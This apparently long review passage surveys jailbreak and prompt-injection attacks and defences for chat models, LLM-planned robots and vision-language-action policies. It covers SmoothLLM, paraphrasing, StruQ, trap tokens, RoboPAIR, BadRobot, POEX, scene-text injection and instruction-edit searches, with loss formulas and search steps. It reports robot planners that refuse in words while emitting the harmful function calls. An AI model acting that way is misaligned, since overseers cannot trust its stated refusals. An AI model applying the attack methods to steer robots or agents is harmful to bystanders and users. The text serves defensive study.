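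Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of surviving in each of ten copies. It succeeds only if at least six copies produce a jailbreak, which happens 0.6% of the time. But if a readable attack survives the typos 80% of the time, it succeeds 97% of the time. Voting therefore helps only when the typos break the attack in most copies.

With more than six copies, Robey and colleagues reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. With two copies, which require only one extra query, the rate fell from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. Against PAIR's readable prompts, the defence cut the success rate by 60% on average across four models, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter.

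The defence multiplies the computation for every query by N and makes ordinary answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues report that a variant avoids this loss by answering the original prompt unless every copy produces a jailbreak. As they describe it, though, the variant would also answer an unaltered attack prompt whenever the typos stopped the attack in even one copy, so it is unclear why it would still protect the model. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) also criticises the loss caused by character changes and proposes random changes that preserve meaning.

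### Paraphrasing

Another defence is to have a second language model rewrite the prompt. The rewrite should keep a sensible request but lose the exact tokens of an adversarial suffix. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo for this.

| Model | GCG | GCG, paraphrased | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It couldn't help much on Alpaca, which complied with most harmful requests even without the suffix. Scores on ordinary instructions fell by about 10%, and by 15% on Guanaco, partly because the paraphraser sometimes answered the instruction instead of rewriting it. Paraphrasing also delays every reply, because the target model can't start until the rewriting is finished.

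Shi and colleagues found no loss of quality when Gemini 1.5 Pro summarised paraphrased emails. Paraphrasing cut the success rate of Beam Search from 99.4% to 0.8%, but it cut TAP's only from 87.8% to 36.4%, because TAP produces readable instructions and a faithful paraphrase preserves their meaning. On Gemini 2.0, paraphrasing made only a marginal difference.

### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

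StruQ and SecAlign address prompt injection by training the model to separate the user's instructions from the data it reads. Both reserve special tokens to mark where the data begins, and a filter deletes these tokens from incoming text so that an attacker can't fake the boundary. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains the command "print a pancake recipe". StruQ trains the model on examples like this one, with the summary as the correct response. SecAlign uses preference training to teach the model to favour the summary over the recipe.

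*StruQ* (2024) claims security against a wide range of hand-written injections, with minimal loss of usefulness, but only improved security against optimised ones. According to Pandya and colleagues, hand-written injections succeed close to 0% of the time against both StruQ and SecAlign. In the original evaluations, GCG succeeds about 60% of the time against StruQ and almost never against SecAlign. But Pandya and colleagues found that GCG could break SecAlign, though not reliably, when the attack was allowed more tokens, and that ASTRA succeeded more often than GCG.

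In 2023, Jain and colleagues found it impractical to train directly on searched attacks, because finding a single string could take hours. They trained on hand-written attacks instead, and GCG still succeeded at least 95% of the time. Google DeepMind later had the resources to train on searched attacks. For Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues generated thousands of successful injections and trained the model to carry out the user's request instead. The table shows the success rate of the best text each attack found, tested on new conversations with the Flash versions of both models.

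| Planted in | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |

The training used the email tools but not the calendar ones. Protection against random-token suffixes carried over to the calendar tools, but protection against TAP mostly did not. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater capability offset some of the training's benefit, since models that follow instructions better can also be easier to attack with readable text.

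### Leading the search into a trap

Snare targets the search itself. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, the method's earlier name, chose 100 tokens that are rare in ordinary text to serve as traps. They then trained a small add-on to the model with four aims:

- A suffix that contains a trap token should have a lower loss for the attacker than a similar suffix without one.
- That loss should still be too high for a jailbreak.
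- The gradient should favour trap tokens, so that a GCG-style shortlist includes them.
- With a trap token present, the model should give a harmless reply that doesn't sound like a refusal, so that an attacker who checks only for refusals stops too early.

If "zither" were a trap, a search on the cooking assistant might change "lamp river seven green" to "lamp zither seven green" because the loss fell slightly, and then make no further progress. If the search succeeded, the defender could recognise the attack by the word "zither".

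Du and colleagues tested Snare against five suffix attacks on three open-weight models and report that the average success rate fell from 53% to 1%. (Their abstract says "below 0.01%", apparently because it treats the fraction 0.01 as a percentage.) The 1% leaves out jailbreaks that contained a trap token. Counting those, 124 of about 1,500 attempts (8%) produced a jailbreak, and 109 of the 124 were traceable. Tracing may help a provider find an attacker, but by then the model has already given the harmful answer. Snare adds almost no delay and uses little memory. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.7 to 1.5 points on two models and by 4.2 on Vicuna 13B.

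Du and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the trap tokens and avoided them, and others who ran the search for up to 4,000 steps. None succeeded, but all of these tests used GCG on Qwen2.5 7B. In a similar test on 25 requests, GCG succeeded only four times without a defence, so zero successes is weak evidence that the defence works. The success rate also stayed at zero when they removed any one or two of the four training aims. Ordinary fine-tuning might therefore provide some of the protection, and a model trained without traps would be a useful control.

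### Attackers who know the defence

Security researchers' standard objection to results like these is that a real attacker can adapt to the defence. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) found that perplexity perfectly separated ordinary prompts from searched ones, but an attack adapted to the filter produced prompts with lower perplexity than the ordinary ones.

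Testing a new model only with old attacks can make it look safer than it is. Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. The success rate was 18%, compared with 92% on Gemini 2.0, but new searches against Gemini 2.5 produced the much higher rates in the table above. In a separate test of eight defences for Gemini 2.0, adapting the attack to the defence gave an equal or higher success rate in 16 of 24 combinations. The older attack did better in the other eight combinations, possibly because the defence gave the search a poor signal without making the model safe. A thorough test therefore needs both old attacks and newly adapted ones.

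Robey and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than ordinary GCG. But they optimised the attack against a simplified substitute for SmoothLLM that has gradients, so a gradient-free search run directly against SmoothLLM might do better.

Jain and colleagues justify using weaker tests. They found it hard to make GCG lower perplexity and jailbreak the model at the same time, and they argue that a defence is valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs. They also note that someone with a model's weights could retrain it to stop refusing. This last argument applies to jailbreaks but not to prompt injection, where the attacker may have a copy of the weights but can't retrain the copy that the victim uses.

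### Readable attacks and current models

Readable attacks have no odd spelling to detect, so the defence has to be based on what the text asks for. Du and colleagues' comparison includes two classifiers that check the request for harmful content before the model replies. Of the attacks, AutoDAN produces readable prompts, and JSAA is a random search based on Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack. The success rates are averages across the three models.

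| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Llama Guard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 35% | 5% | 4% | 12% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 46% | 46% | 38% | 31% | 2% |
| JSAA | 85% | 85% | 51% | 40% | 0% |

The perplexity filter did nothing against AutoDAN or JSAA. SmoothLLM worked well against JSAA on Llama 3 but poorly on the other two models, although Robey and colleagues had reported near-zero attack success for the same kind of random search. WildGuard, a content classifier, stopped almost all the attacks, but such classifiers are less suited to prompt injection, where the planted instruction may itself be harmless. When Shi and colleagues used a content classifier to detect injections, it wrongly flagged 31% of harmless emails with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 82% with Flash.

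Checking the model's action worked better. One classifier receives the user's request and the model's proposed action, but not the planted text. If the user asked for a summary and the model proposes sending an email, the classifier blocks it. Shi and colleagues found this the strongest of the defences they tested, even against adaptive attacks, but it can miss an attack whose goal resembles the user's, such as forwarding emails to the wrong address. A written warning not to reveal private data, placed after the retrieved text, reduced TAP's success rate on Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2% in the calendar test. The warning could also stop the model from sharing data when the user wants it to.

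Deployed models now combine several such layers, and their measured robustness depends heavily on the number of attempts. In the 2026 prompt-injection results given earlier, the success rate against Claude Opus 5 rose tenfold, to 2.0%, when attackers had 15 attempts instead of one.

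## Robots whose language model writes the plan

Suppose the cooking assistant now controls a robot arm in a kitchen. Its standing instructions list the functions it may call, such as grasp(object), move_to(place) and open_gripper(). When someone asks for the flour, the model writes a short program from these functions, and other software turns the program into movement. An attacker can search for input that makes the model comply, as with a chat model, but the program it writes also has to run. If an attack gets the reply "Sure! make_pancake()", a judge built for chat models might count it as a success, but the arm would stay still because make_pancake() isn't one of the available functions.

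### RoboPAIR

PAIR is an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) reports that PAIR's prompts often asked robots for information, such as a tutorial, instead of actions. When the robot's model did write code, the code often called functions that didn't exist or didn't account for obstacles in the room.

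RoboPAIR, a version of PAIR for robots, gives the attacker model a list of the robot's functions and some examples of harmful actions, and instructs the judge to take code into account. It also adds a syntax checker, another language model that scores from 1 to 10 whether the reply uses only functions the robot has. The judge might give "Sure! make_pancake()" a 10, but the syntax checker would give it a 1 because the robot has no such function. The search stops if both scores are 10. Otherwise the attacker model receives the scores and writes a new prompt, for up to ten rounds, and the highest-scoring prompt becomes the final attack.

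Robey and colleagues tested three systems with different levels of access:

- Dolphins, a driving model from NVIDIA that reads video and text, has public weights.
- The Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath, used GPT-4o as its planner. The attacker knew the planner's instructions and the software design but could not change the controllers.
- The Go2, a commercial robot dog from Unitree, used GPT-3.5 and accepted only voice commands.

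Each system was tested on seven harmful tasks, with five trials per task. The tasks for Dolphins included planning to run a red light and to hit pedestrians. The tasks for the two robots included blocking an emergency exit, entering a forbidden zone and colliding with a person.

| Method | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5/35 | 1/35 | 3/35 |
| Refused request repeated with fewer details | 35/35 | 32/35 | 34/35 |
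| Hand-written template | 33/35 | 30/35 | 31/35 |
| PAIR | 9/35 | 5/35 | 17/35 |
| RoboPAIR | 35/35 | 35/35 | 35/35 |

These results date from 2024. PAIR succeeded in only 31 of 105 trials, so the changes for robots helped. It is unclear how much the syntax checker contributed, because an attacker model given the list of functions should also request fewer functions that don't exist. The search added little, since repeating a refused request with fewer details worked in 101 of 105 trials. Robey and colleagues ask whether automated attacks are needed against robots this easy to fool.

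The criteria for success also differed. The Go2 had to carry out the action, while Dolphins, which was tested without a moving vehicle, only had to describe a dangerous plan.

RoboPAIR uses only the text of the model's replies, even when the attacker has the weights. The attacker must also know the robot's functions, which Robey and colleagues obtained for the Go2 robot dog by asking it to repeat its instructions. They then gave those instructions to GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's interface, ran the search there, and read the finished prompts to the dog, so the search required no rollouts. An attacker can do the same with any robot whose planner is a publicly available language model, provided they can learn or guess the robot's instructions.

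### Refusing in words, acting in code

Many planners return a spoken reply and a list of function calls in separate fields. In *BadRobot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that a model can refuse in the reply and still fill in the function calls. A kitchen robot might say "Sorry, I can't make pancakes" while the function-call field contains grasp(pan) and move_to(stove). The control software reads only the function calls, so the robot carries them out. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training covers ordinary language much better than code.

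A judge that looks for refusal phrases would record this attack as a failure. The usual target string has the opposite problem, because a search may make "Sure" more likely without changing the function calls. Hofer and colleagues found that a plain confirmation was a better target than a tool call for software agents, but targeting a confirmation is risky if a robot's words and actions can differ.

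BadRobot consists of three attacks. One puts the request into a role-play, another adds a fixed sentence that insists on a complete list of actions, and the third has GPT rephrase the request as a harmless-sounding movement. The text is hand-written apart from GPT's rephrasing, and none of the attacks uses feedback from the robot to search for better wording. Zhang and colleagues ruled out gradient-based attacks because a robot's user has no access to the model's weights, and query-based search because it needs too many queries.

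They tested the attacks on 277 harmful requests. The table shows how often each model, all from 2023 or 2024, produced the harmful action.

| Model | Direct request | Role-play | Demand for actions | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25% | 83% | 66% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39% | 88% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 45% | 54% | 49% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 24% | 40% | 36% | 58% |
| Yi-Vision | 49% | 79% | 65% | 74% |

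Five types of jailbreak prompts written for chatbots lowered the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 25% with no attack to between 1% and 14%, because they conflicted with the model's role as a robot. Even when the model agreed to a request, it tended to answer as a chatbot and produce no actions. On a real robot arm, BadRobot succeeded 68.57% of the time on 35 requests, compared with 22.85% for direct requests.

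*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) repeated both studies' attacks on a newer model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, using six sets of 90 or 100 scenes each. Across the sets, success rates ranged from 17% to 81% for RoboPAIR, from 29% to 99% for BadRobot's rephrasing attack, and from 1% to 30% for BadRobot's demand for actions.

The low figures for the demand for actions may be misleading. To simplify scoring, Yeke and colleagues told the model to answer only "okay" or "deny". The attack works by getting a model to emit the action even while refusing in words, but this test counts such a model as denying the request. The test also can't show whether an accepted request would have led to a working plan.

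A defence called RoboGuard lowered RoboPAIR's success rate from 81% to 31% on one set of scenes but left the rephrasing attack at 94%. RoboGuard first translates the instruction into a plan, and Yeke and colleagues found that the translation sometimes drops words such as "boiling" or "violently" that make the request dangerous.

### Searching for a plan that runs

A program can fail even if it calls only functions the robot has. If the kitchen robot runs move_to(bowl) and open_gripper() without first grasping the flour, the code passes a syntax check but nothing falls into the bowl. *POEX* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires the whole plan to be executable. Its evaluator uses four language-model agents to check whether the model accepted the request and whether the plan is harmful, logically sound and concise.

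Lu and colleagues tested 20 models and concluded that existing jailbreaks do not carry over to robots, whether or not the attacker has the weights. The 2026 survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* gives the same reasons as Lu and colleagues for why GCG suffixes and role-play prompts carry over poorly: the resulting plans often contain logical errors or invented functions.

POEX does search for an adversarial suffix, but it uses gradients. Instead of aiming for a target string, it compares the internal activations of the safety-trained model with those of a model without safety training. If h and h′ are the two sets of activations, the search minimises

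L = −cos(h, h′)

where cos is the cosine similarity. Suppose a suffix raises the similarity from 0.2 to 0.7. The loss falls from −0.2 to −0.7, and the safety-trained model should behave more like the other one. This could help with executability as well as refusals, since a model that has no objection to a request will normally try to write working code. POEX also restricts the suffix to English words so that a speech recogniser can transcribe it.

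Across three open-weight models and 150 harmful instructions, the robot's model accepted 70% of requests on average, and 60% of all requests led to successful execution. Lu and colleagues report that the suffixes also transferred to models whose weights the attacker did not have.

RoboPAIR, BadRobot and POEX don't test gradient-free token search. An attacker who can see the model's scores could use a function call such as grasp(flour) as the target string and keep random token swaps that make it more likely. Robey and colleagues prefer readable prompts because many commercial robots accept only voice commands. They also want a search to take few rounds, because robots tend to have little computing power and can't process queries in batches. Neither concern applies if the robot accepts typed text and the attacker can search on a copy of its planner, as the team did for the Go2.

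### False descriptions of the scene

A planner also receives a description of the robot's surroundings, usually written by perception software. The description may list the objects in the room, their positions, what the robot can do with them and whether the last action worked. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who can alter parts of this description but not the user's instruction, the model or the control software.

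Suppose the user asks for flour, and the records list flour in jar 1 and salt in jar 2. If the attacker swaps the labels, the planner writes grasp(jar_2) and the robot fetches the salt. Safety training doesn't help, because no one has made a harmful request.

The attack, Environment State-Text Injection (ESTI), builds the false records by fixed rules, with no search. The records must keep their usual format, mention only objects and actions that exist, and agree with one another. The attacker chooses the goal beforehand and does not adjust the text to the planner's replies.

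Liu and colleagues tested ESTI on household programs in VirtualHome (with a planner called ProgPrompt), a robot arm in RLBench (with VoxPoser), and indoor tasks in AI2-THOR. The language model was DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each cell of the table lists the share of plans that adopted the attacker's goal, then the share of rollouts that achieved it.

| Attack | VirtualHome | RLBench | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|
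| Adversarial suffix (EIRAD) | 40% / 19% | 74% / 34% | 17% / 13% |
| Planted command | 66% / 32% | 87% / 34% | 88% / 38% |
| BadRobot's rephrasing | 75% / 21% | 92% / 34% | 55% / 23% |
| ESTI | 100% / 47% | 97% / 42% | 100% / 48% |

ESTI changed nearly every plan, but fewer than half of the rollouts ended as the attacker wanted. The robots' general unreliability may explain much of this gap. Without an attack, they completed only 45%, 25% and 69% of their ordinary tasks in the three simulators. The table covers only tasks that they could complete, but the attacker's goal is a different and possibly harder task.

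The EIRAD results are rare evidence of how adversarial suffixes affect planners from 2026. With GPT-5.6-luna as the planner, the suffix changed 60% of plans in VirtualHome and 76% in RLBench, but only 7% in AI2-THOR. Liu and colleagues describe EIRAD only as an attack that uses an adversarial suffix and give no query budget, so the results can't show how well a new search against each planner would work.

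ESTI's success depended heavily on the form of the false records. The full version changed 100% of plans, but the rate fell to 12.5% when the false information appeared in an unsuitable type of record and to 37.5% when the records contradicted one another. An automated search might find better wording, but it would have to keep to the same format.

Liu and colleagues also tried the attack on a real humanoid robot that had to walk a set route and return to its starting point. The attack made it leave the route halfway and walk towards a computer. The planner received no camera images, only a description of the room that the researchers typed in and then altered for the attack. The test shows that a false description can redirect a real robot, but not that an attacker could make the robot's sensors produce one.

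An attacker might instead place a written sign where the robot's camera will see it. According to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), such attacks succeed much less often when a second model call compares the robot's plan with the user's command. The same check might not catch the swapped jars. If the second call also reads the false records, fetching jar 2 looks like the right way to get flour.

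### Planted text in a team of robots

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested planted text in an AI2-THOR kitchen where GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, controlled up to three robots. They wrote five kinds of injection by hand and added them either to the task instruction or to a robot's observations, as if the robot had read a sign. The robots had no text recognition, so the team inserted the text directly. If robots had to read the signs themselves, misreadings would probably lower the attacks' success rates. Each combination of settings had only five runs, so one run can change a rate by 20 percentage points.

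With one robot, the attacker's goal was to break a mug and an egg. A bare command in the observations achieved 20% of this goal on average, while a false notice that both objects were contaminated achieved 70%. On a goal with four dependent steps, the false notice achieved 15% when placed in the observations and 40% when placed in the task instruction. Nagaraja and colleagues say this is because the planning module does not read the observations, but they later describe the same module reading them.

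In the team tests, a single model call chose the next action for every robot. The researchers planted the false notice in one robot's observations and recorded whether the others joined in.

| Team | Robot with planted text | Other robots that joined in |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob | Alice | Bob in 5 of 5 runs |
| Alice, Bob | Bob | Alice in 0 of 5 |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Alice | Bob in 3 of 5, Charlie in 3 of 5 |
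| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Charlie | Alice and Bob in 0 of 5 |

The attack spread only to robots listed later in the prompt. A language model reads the whole prompt before it writes the first action, so for a single call, Nagaraja and colleagues can't be right that this happens because the model has already chosen Alice's action when it reaches Bob's observations. The model may instead give extra jobs to robots later in the list. When both Alice and Bob had the planted text, Bob took an average of 7.2 harmful actions per run and Alice took 2.4.

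Giving each robot its own model call stopped the spread. When the text was in Alice's observations, Bob joined in on none of the five runs with separate calls, compared with eight of ten with a shared call (five of five in the first experiment and three of five in a repeat). Even with separate calls, Alice still followed the text in her observations.

The team then tried to get around this defence by rewriting the planted text by hand. Eleven versions, each run once, failed to make Bob take a harmful action. A twelfth, which presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food Bob was carrying, worked in one of five runs. Some of the eleven may be just as effective, since an attack with a 20% success rate has an 80% chance of failing on a single run. An automated search would also need many rollouts per candidate to tell a weak attack from a useless one.

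## Policies that turn an instruction into movement

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy turns the instruction and each new camera image directly into the robot's next movement. Many VLA policies never learn to refuse, because they are trained to imitate recorded demonstrations of instructions being carried out. An attacker who controls the whole instruction can therefore ask these policies for a harmful movement directly. In most of the attacks below, the victim is a user whose instruction someone alters before it reaches the robot.

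The form of a policy's output also affects what an attacker can measure. A typical action for a robot arm has seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the change in rotation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA, an open-weight policy from 2024, sorts each number into one of 256 bins and writes the bin as a token, so an attacker can use action tokens as the target string. Many other policies output continuous numbers, often for several actions at a time, and the attacker has to measure distances between movements instead. Continuous numbers can help an attacker who sees only the output, because a robot's movement can shift a millimetre at a time and show small improvements, while a chat model may return the same refusal until an attack is close to succeeding.

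The harder problem is that the policy uses the same instruction at every step while the scene changes. Suppose a user tells the kitchen robot to "put the egg in the pan", and an attacker wants the egg in the bowl. A misspelling might send the gripper slightly towards the bowl at first. The same misspelling then has to keep producing the right movements as the camera view changes and the robot grasps, lifts, carries and releases the egg. A test on one image can't show whether the misspelling will work throughout the task.

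Only a rollout can show what the robot ends up doing, and rollouts are slow. At one minute each, the 256,000 evaluations in a full GCG run would take about 178 days, not counting the time to reset the scene between rollouts. An attacker can save time by running simulations in parallel, or by giving the policy saved images and reading the movement it outputs without running the robot.

### Edits that make the robot fail

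In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenVLA with a set of methods they call VLA-Fool. They ran the attacks on LIBERO, a simulated robot-arm benchmark with four suites of household tasks: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

Their white-box attack adapts GCG to the words that matter most in robot instructions. It finds the position in the instruction where the gradient is largest and collects possible replacements. Some come from neighbouring embeddings or a masked language model, and others from a list of one particular kind of change. The search keeps the replacement that moves the robot's action furthest from the correct one, provided it is the same part of speech as the original word. Yan and colleagues ran a separate search for each of four kinds of change:

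- vague references, such as "the item" for "the egg";
- altered attributes, such as "blue" for "red";
- looser spatial words, such as "near" for "between";
- negations and changed comparisons, such as "second smallest" for "smallest".

The tests also included three black-box edits that involve no search. One adds a command after the instruction to disregard what came before, another adds a string of random code after the instruction, and the third puts a misleading role description in front of it. The table shows how often the robot failed its task.

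| Edit | Access | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCG | White-box | 74% | 80% | 88% | 75% | 79% |
| Vague references | White-box | 50% | 83% | 88% | 75% | 74% |
| Altered attributes | White-box | 33% | 83% | 55% | 54% | 56% |
| Looser spatial words | White-box | 40% | 43% | 37% | 50% | 43% |
| Negations and comparisons | White-box | 37% | 47% | 45% | 75% | 51% |
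| Command to disregard | Black-box | 69% | 53% | 88% | 75% | 71% |
| Random code | Black-box | 69% | 77% | 100% | 83% | 82% |
| Misleading role | Black-box | 24% | 63% | 33% | 41% | 40% |

(The averages are recalculated from the four suites. The paper prints 39.88% for spatial words and 52.32% for negations, which don't match its own columns.)

Random code did as well as GCG without using gradients or test queries, so an attacker who only wants the robot to fail may not need a search.

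Some of these failures would have happened without the attack. Yan and colleagues' results table gives no failure rate for unaltered instructions. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) found that a public version of OpenVLA trained on LIBERO failed 24% of the time with unaltered instructions, and 46% on the Long suite. If Yan and colleagues' version was similar, ordinary failures could account for more than half of the 43% failure rate for looser spatial words.

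The searches can also change the meaning of the instruction, just as word substitution can change the meaning of a film review. If an edit turns "the red mug" into "the blue mug", a robot that picks up the blue mug has followed its instruction, but the test records a failure because it still checks for the red one.

Making a robot fail is also much easier than making it do something in particular. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, re-ran earlier attacks on three policies and found that they mostly caused task failure or a motionless arm, not a sequence of actions the attacker had chosen. Among these attacks was RoboGCG, an adaptation of GCG that adds searched tokens to the instruction. Li and colleagues measured how often the arm stayed still for the whole run:

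| Policy | Arm motionless under RoboGCG |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 79% |
| SpatialVLA | 7% |
| π0-fast | 0% |

They attribute such differences to how each policy encodes actions, since OpenVLA's simple bins seem easier to attack than π0-fast's compressed action tokens. The attack may still have affected π0-fast despite the 0% result, because an arm that moved but did the wrong thing wouldn't count. Li and colleagues also altered the policies' training data so that a trigger word and object would set off a chosen sequence of actions. This worked 58% of the time on average, but it requires access to the training data, which someone who can only edit instructions doesn't have.

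### An attacker trained on rollouts

*SABER* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, March 2026) moves most of the search into a training phase. The attacker is a small language model, Qwen2.5 3B, with tools to replace, add or remove tokens, to introduce typing errors, and to insert whole clauses. For each instruction, it first uses a tool to find a place to edit and then makes the change.

To train the attacker, Wu and colleagues ran the robot policy in simulation on the original instruction and again on the edited one. In the version meant to cause task failure, the attacker earned a reward of 1 if the first run succeeded and the second failed, minus a penalty for using many tools or changing many characters. They ran several attacks on the same scene and used reinforcement learning to make the better ones more likely. The attacker never received gradients from the robot policy. It started from examples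 written by GPT-5 mini, and without these, training produced a much weaker attacker.

Wu and colleagues trained the attacker against only one policy, π0.5, on seven tasks from each LIBERO suite. They then tested it on the other three tasks in each suite, against π0.5 and five more policies. The policies' average success rate fell from 93.9% to 73.3%.

| Suite | Success without attack | Success with attack | Drop in points |
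|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 95.6% | 86.7% | 8.9 |
| Object | 97.8% | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| Goal | 100% | 51.1% | 48.9 |
| Long | 82.2% | 66.7% | 15.5 |

The Goal suite accounts for about 60% of the total drop. All of its tasks take place in the same scene, so the policy needs the instruction to identify the task. In the other suites, the objects or their positions vary between tasks, so a policy may be able to infer the task from the image even if the text is damaged. The Goal result comes from only three held-out tasks, each run five times per policy.

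Early in training, the attacker inserted whole clauses, but later it mostly used token edits, which change individual words. Typing errors contributed little to its successes. When it aimed for task failure, it changed 13 characters on average, well below the limit of 200. That limit hardly restricts the attacker, since "put the egg in the pan" has only 22 characters. Even 13 characters are enough to swap "pan" for "bowl". Wu and colleagues penalise long edits but describe no check that the instruction keeps its meaning, so in some of the failures the robot may have correctly done a different task.

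It is unclear how much the training helped. An untrained GPT-5 mini with the same tools lowered the success rate by 14.5 points and SABER lowered it by 16.7, apparently on π0.5. Each policy was tested on 60 episodes, so the 2.2-point difference is little more than one episode (1.7 points). Training had a clearer effect on the size of the edits, which averaged 76 characters across SABER's three objectives and 169 for GPT-5 mini.

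Wu and colleagues report no test with random edits of the same length. This omission is important because random code worked so well against OpenVLA. If random changes of 13 characters also lowered the policies' scores by 15 or 20 points, the results would mainly show that the policies can't handle unfamiliar wording.

The other two objectives were longer action sequences and more violations of physical limits, such as collisions or excessive force. Separately trained attackers increased sequence length by 55% and violations by 33% on average. A robot that fails usually keeps trying until time runs out, so the longer sequences may partly reflect ordinary task failures. Violations more than doubled on the Goal suite but barely changed on Spatial and Object.

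### Steering the robot to a chosen result

Puthumanaillam and colleagues give the attacker a harder goal, which is to make the robot complete a different task of the attacker's choosing while the instruction still looks like the original with a typing error. The attacker supplies one text before the rollout begins and can't change the policy, the scene or anything else.

A candidate text has to pass four checks:

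- It differs from the original by at most 12 characters.
- It is a readable instruction, without invisible characters or long strings of junk.
- It contains no word for the attacker's target, no synonym for it, and no phrase such as "instead" or "ignore".
- It still expresses the original command.

The last check has three parts. After automatic spelling correction, the text must have the same verb, object, relation and destination as the original. Of all the robot's known commands, the original must be the closest match. A language model must also rate the task as unchanged, with a confidence of at least 0.8. In the kitchen example, "put the egg in the paan" would pass, but "put the egg in the bowl" would not. These checks are much stricter than SABER's limit on characters, and they rule out most edits that would give the robot a new command.

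To score a candidate, the attacker compares the policy's movements under three texts. Given a saved camera image, the policy produces one movement for the original instruction, one for a plain statement of the attacker's task, and one for the candidate. The plain statement serves only as a guide during the search. If A, A_orig and A_target are the three movements, the distances are

d_target = |A − A_target|² / |A_orig − A_target|²

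d_orig = |A − A_orig|² / |A_orig − A_target|²

and the score, which the attacker wants to minimise, is

max(0, d_target − d_orig + 0.05) + 0.5 × d_target + 0.02 × (characters changed)

The attacker averages the first two terms over many saved images, with more weight on early steps and on images where the original and target movements differ most.

Suppose the pan is on the left and the bowl is on the right. Given the current image, the policy moves the gripper 2 cm left for "put the egg in the pan" and 2 cm right for "put the egg in the bowl". Two candidate edits to the instruction each change two characters.

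| Candidate | Movement | d_target | d_orig | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 cm right | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| B | 1 cm left | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.87 |

Candidate A is clearly better, although neither has made the robot move an egg yet. The attacker learned this from the policy's ordinary output, without probabilities or a target string.

The search begins with two rollouts, one for the original instruction and one for the attacker's task, and saves the images from both. It then repeats these steps up to eight times:

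1. Generate 512 candidates by changing characters, spaces, punctuation or tokens, and discard those that fail the checks.
2. Score the rest on the saved images.
3. Run up to 16 of the most promising candidates as full rollouts.
4. Add the images from up to four of these rollouts to the saved set, and record what the policy would do in each under the original instruction and the attacker's task.

Each candidate leads the robot into situations that the first two rollouts didn't cover, and step 4 corrects for this. Once a candidate succeeds, the attacker undoes its edits one at a time, running the robot again after each change, and keeps only the edits the attack needs.

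Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested which parts of the search mattered, using π0.5 on the Goal suite.

| Search | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random edits that pass the checks | 11.7% |
| Scoring on fixed images | 54.8% |
| Comparison with the attacker's task only | 71.6% |
| No images added from new rollouts | 79.3% |
| Full method | 95.1% |

This is the kind of control that SABER lacks, and it shows that random typing errors seldom send the robot to a particular target. The gain from 79.3% to 95.1% supports the decision to add new images. (Both the second and fourth rows leave out this step. The fourth does better, presumably because it still uses rollouts to choose among candidates.)

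The full method may not be gradient-free, because some of the candidates could come from gradients if the policy's weights were available. Puthumanaillam and colleagues say the attack works without gradients, and any gradient-based candidate had to pass the same checks and rollouts as the others. But they don't report how many of the successful edits came from gradients, or give results without gradient-based candidates.

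### How many rollouts the search needs

The full search uses at most 128 rollouts (eight rounds of 16), plus the first two and those needed to trim the edits. At one minute each, 128 rollouts take just over two hours, while 256,000 would take 178 days. The search rejects nearly all candidates using saved images, which requires only computing time.

The paper also reports an average of 41.6 policy queries per successful attack on π0.5, but this can't be the total under the paper's own definition, which counts every run of the policy on one image, including those in the first two rollouts. In Wu and colleagues' tests, π0.5 needed about 105 actions for a Goal task. At five actions per query, that makes 21 queries per rollout, so the first two rollouts alone would use about 42. Scoring just 100 candidates on those 42 images, with the three samples per image that the paper specifies, would add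 12,600 queries. The reported figure may count rollouts or something similar.

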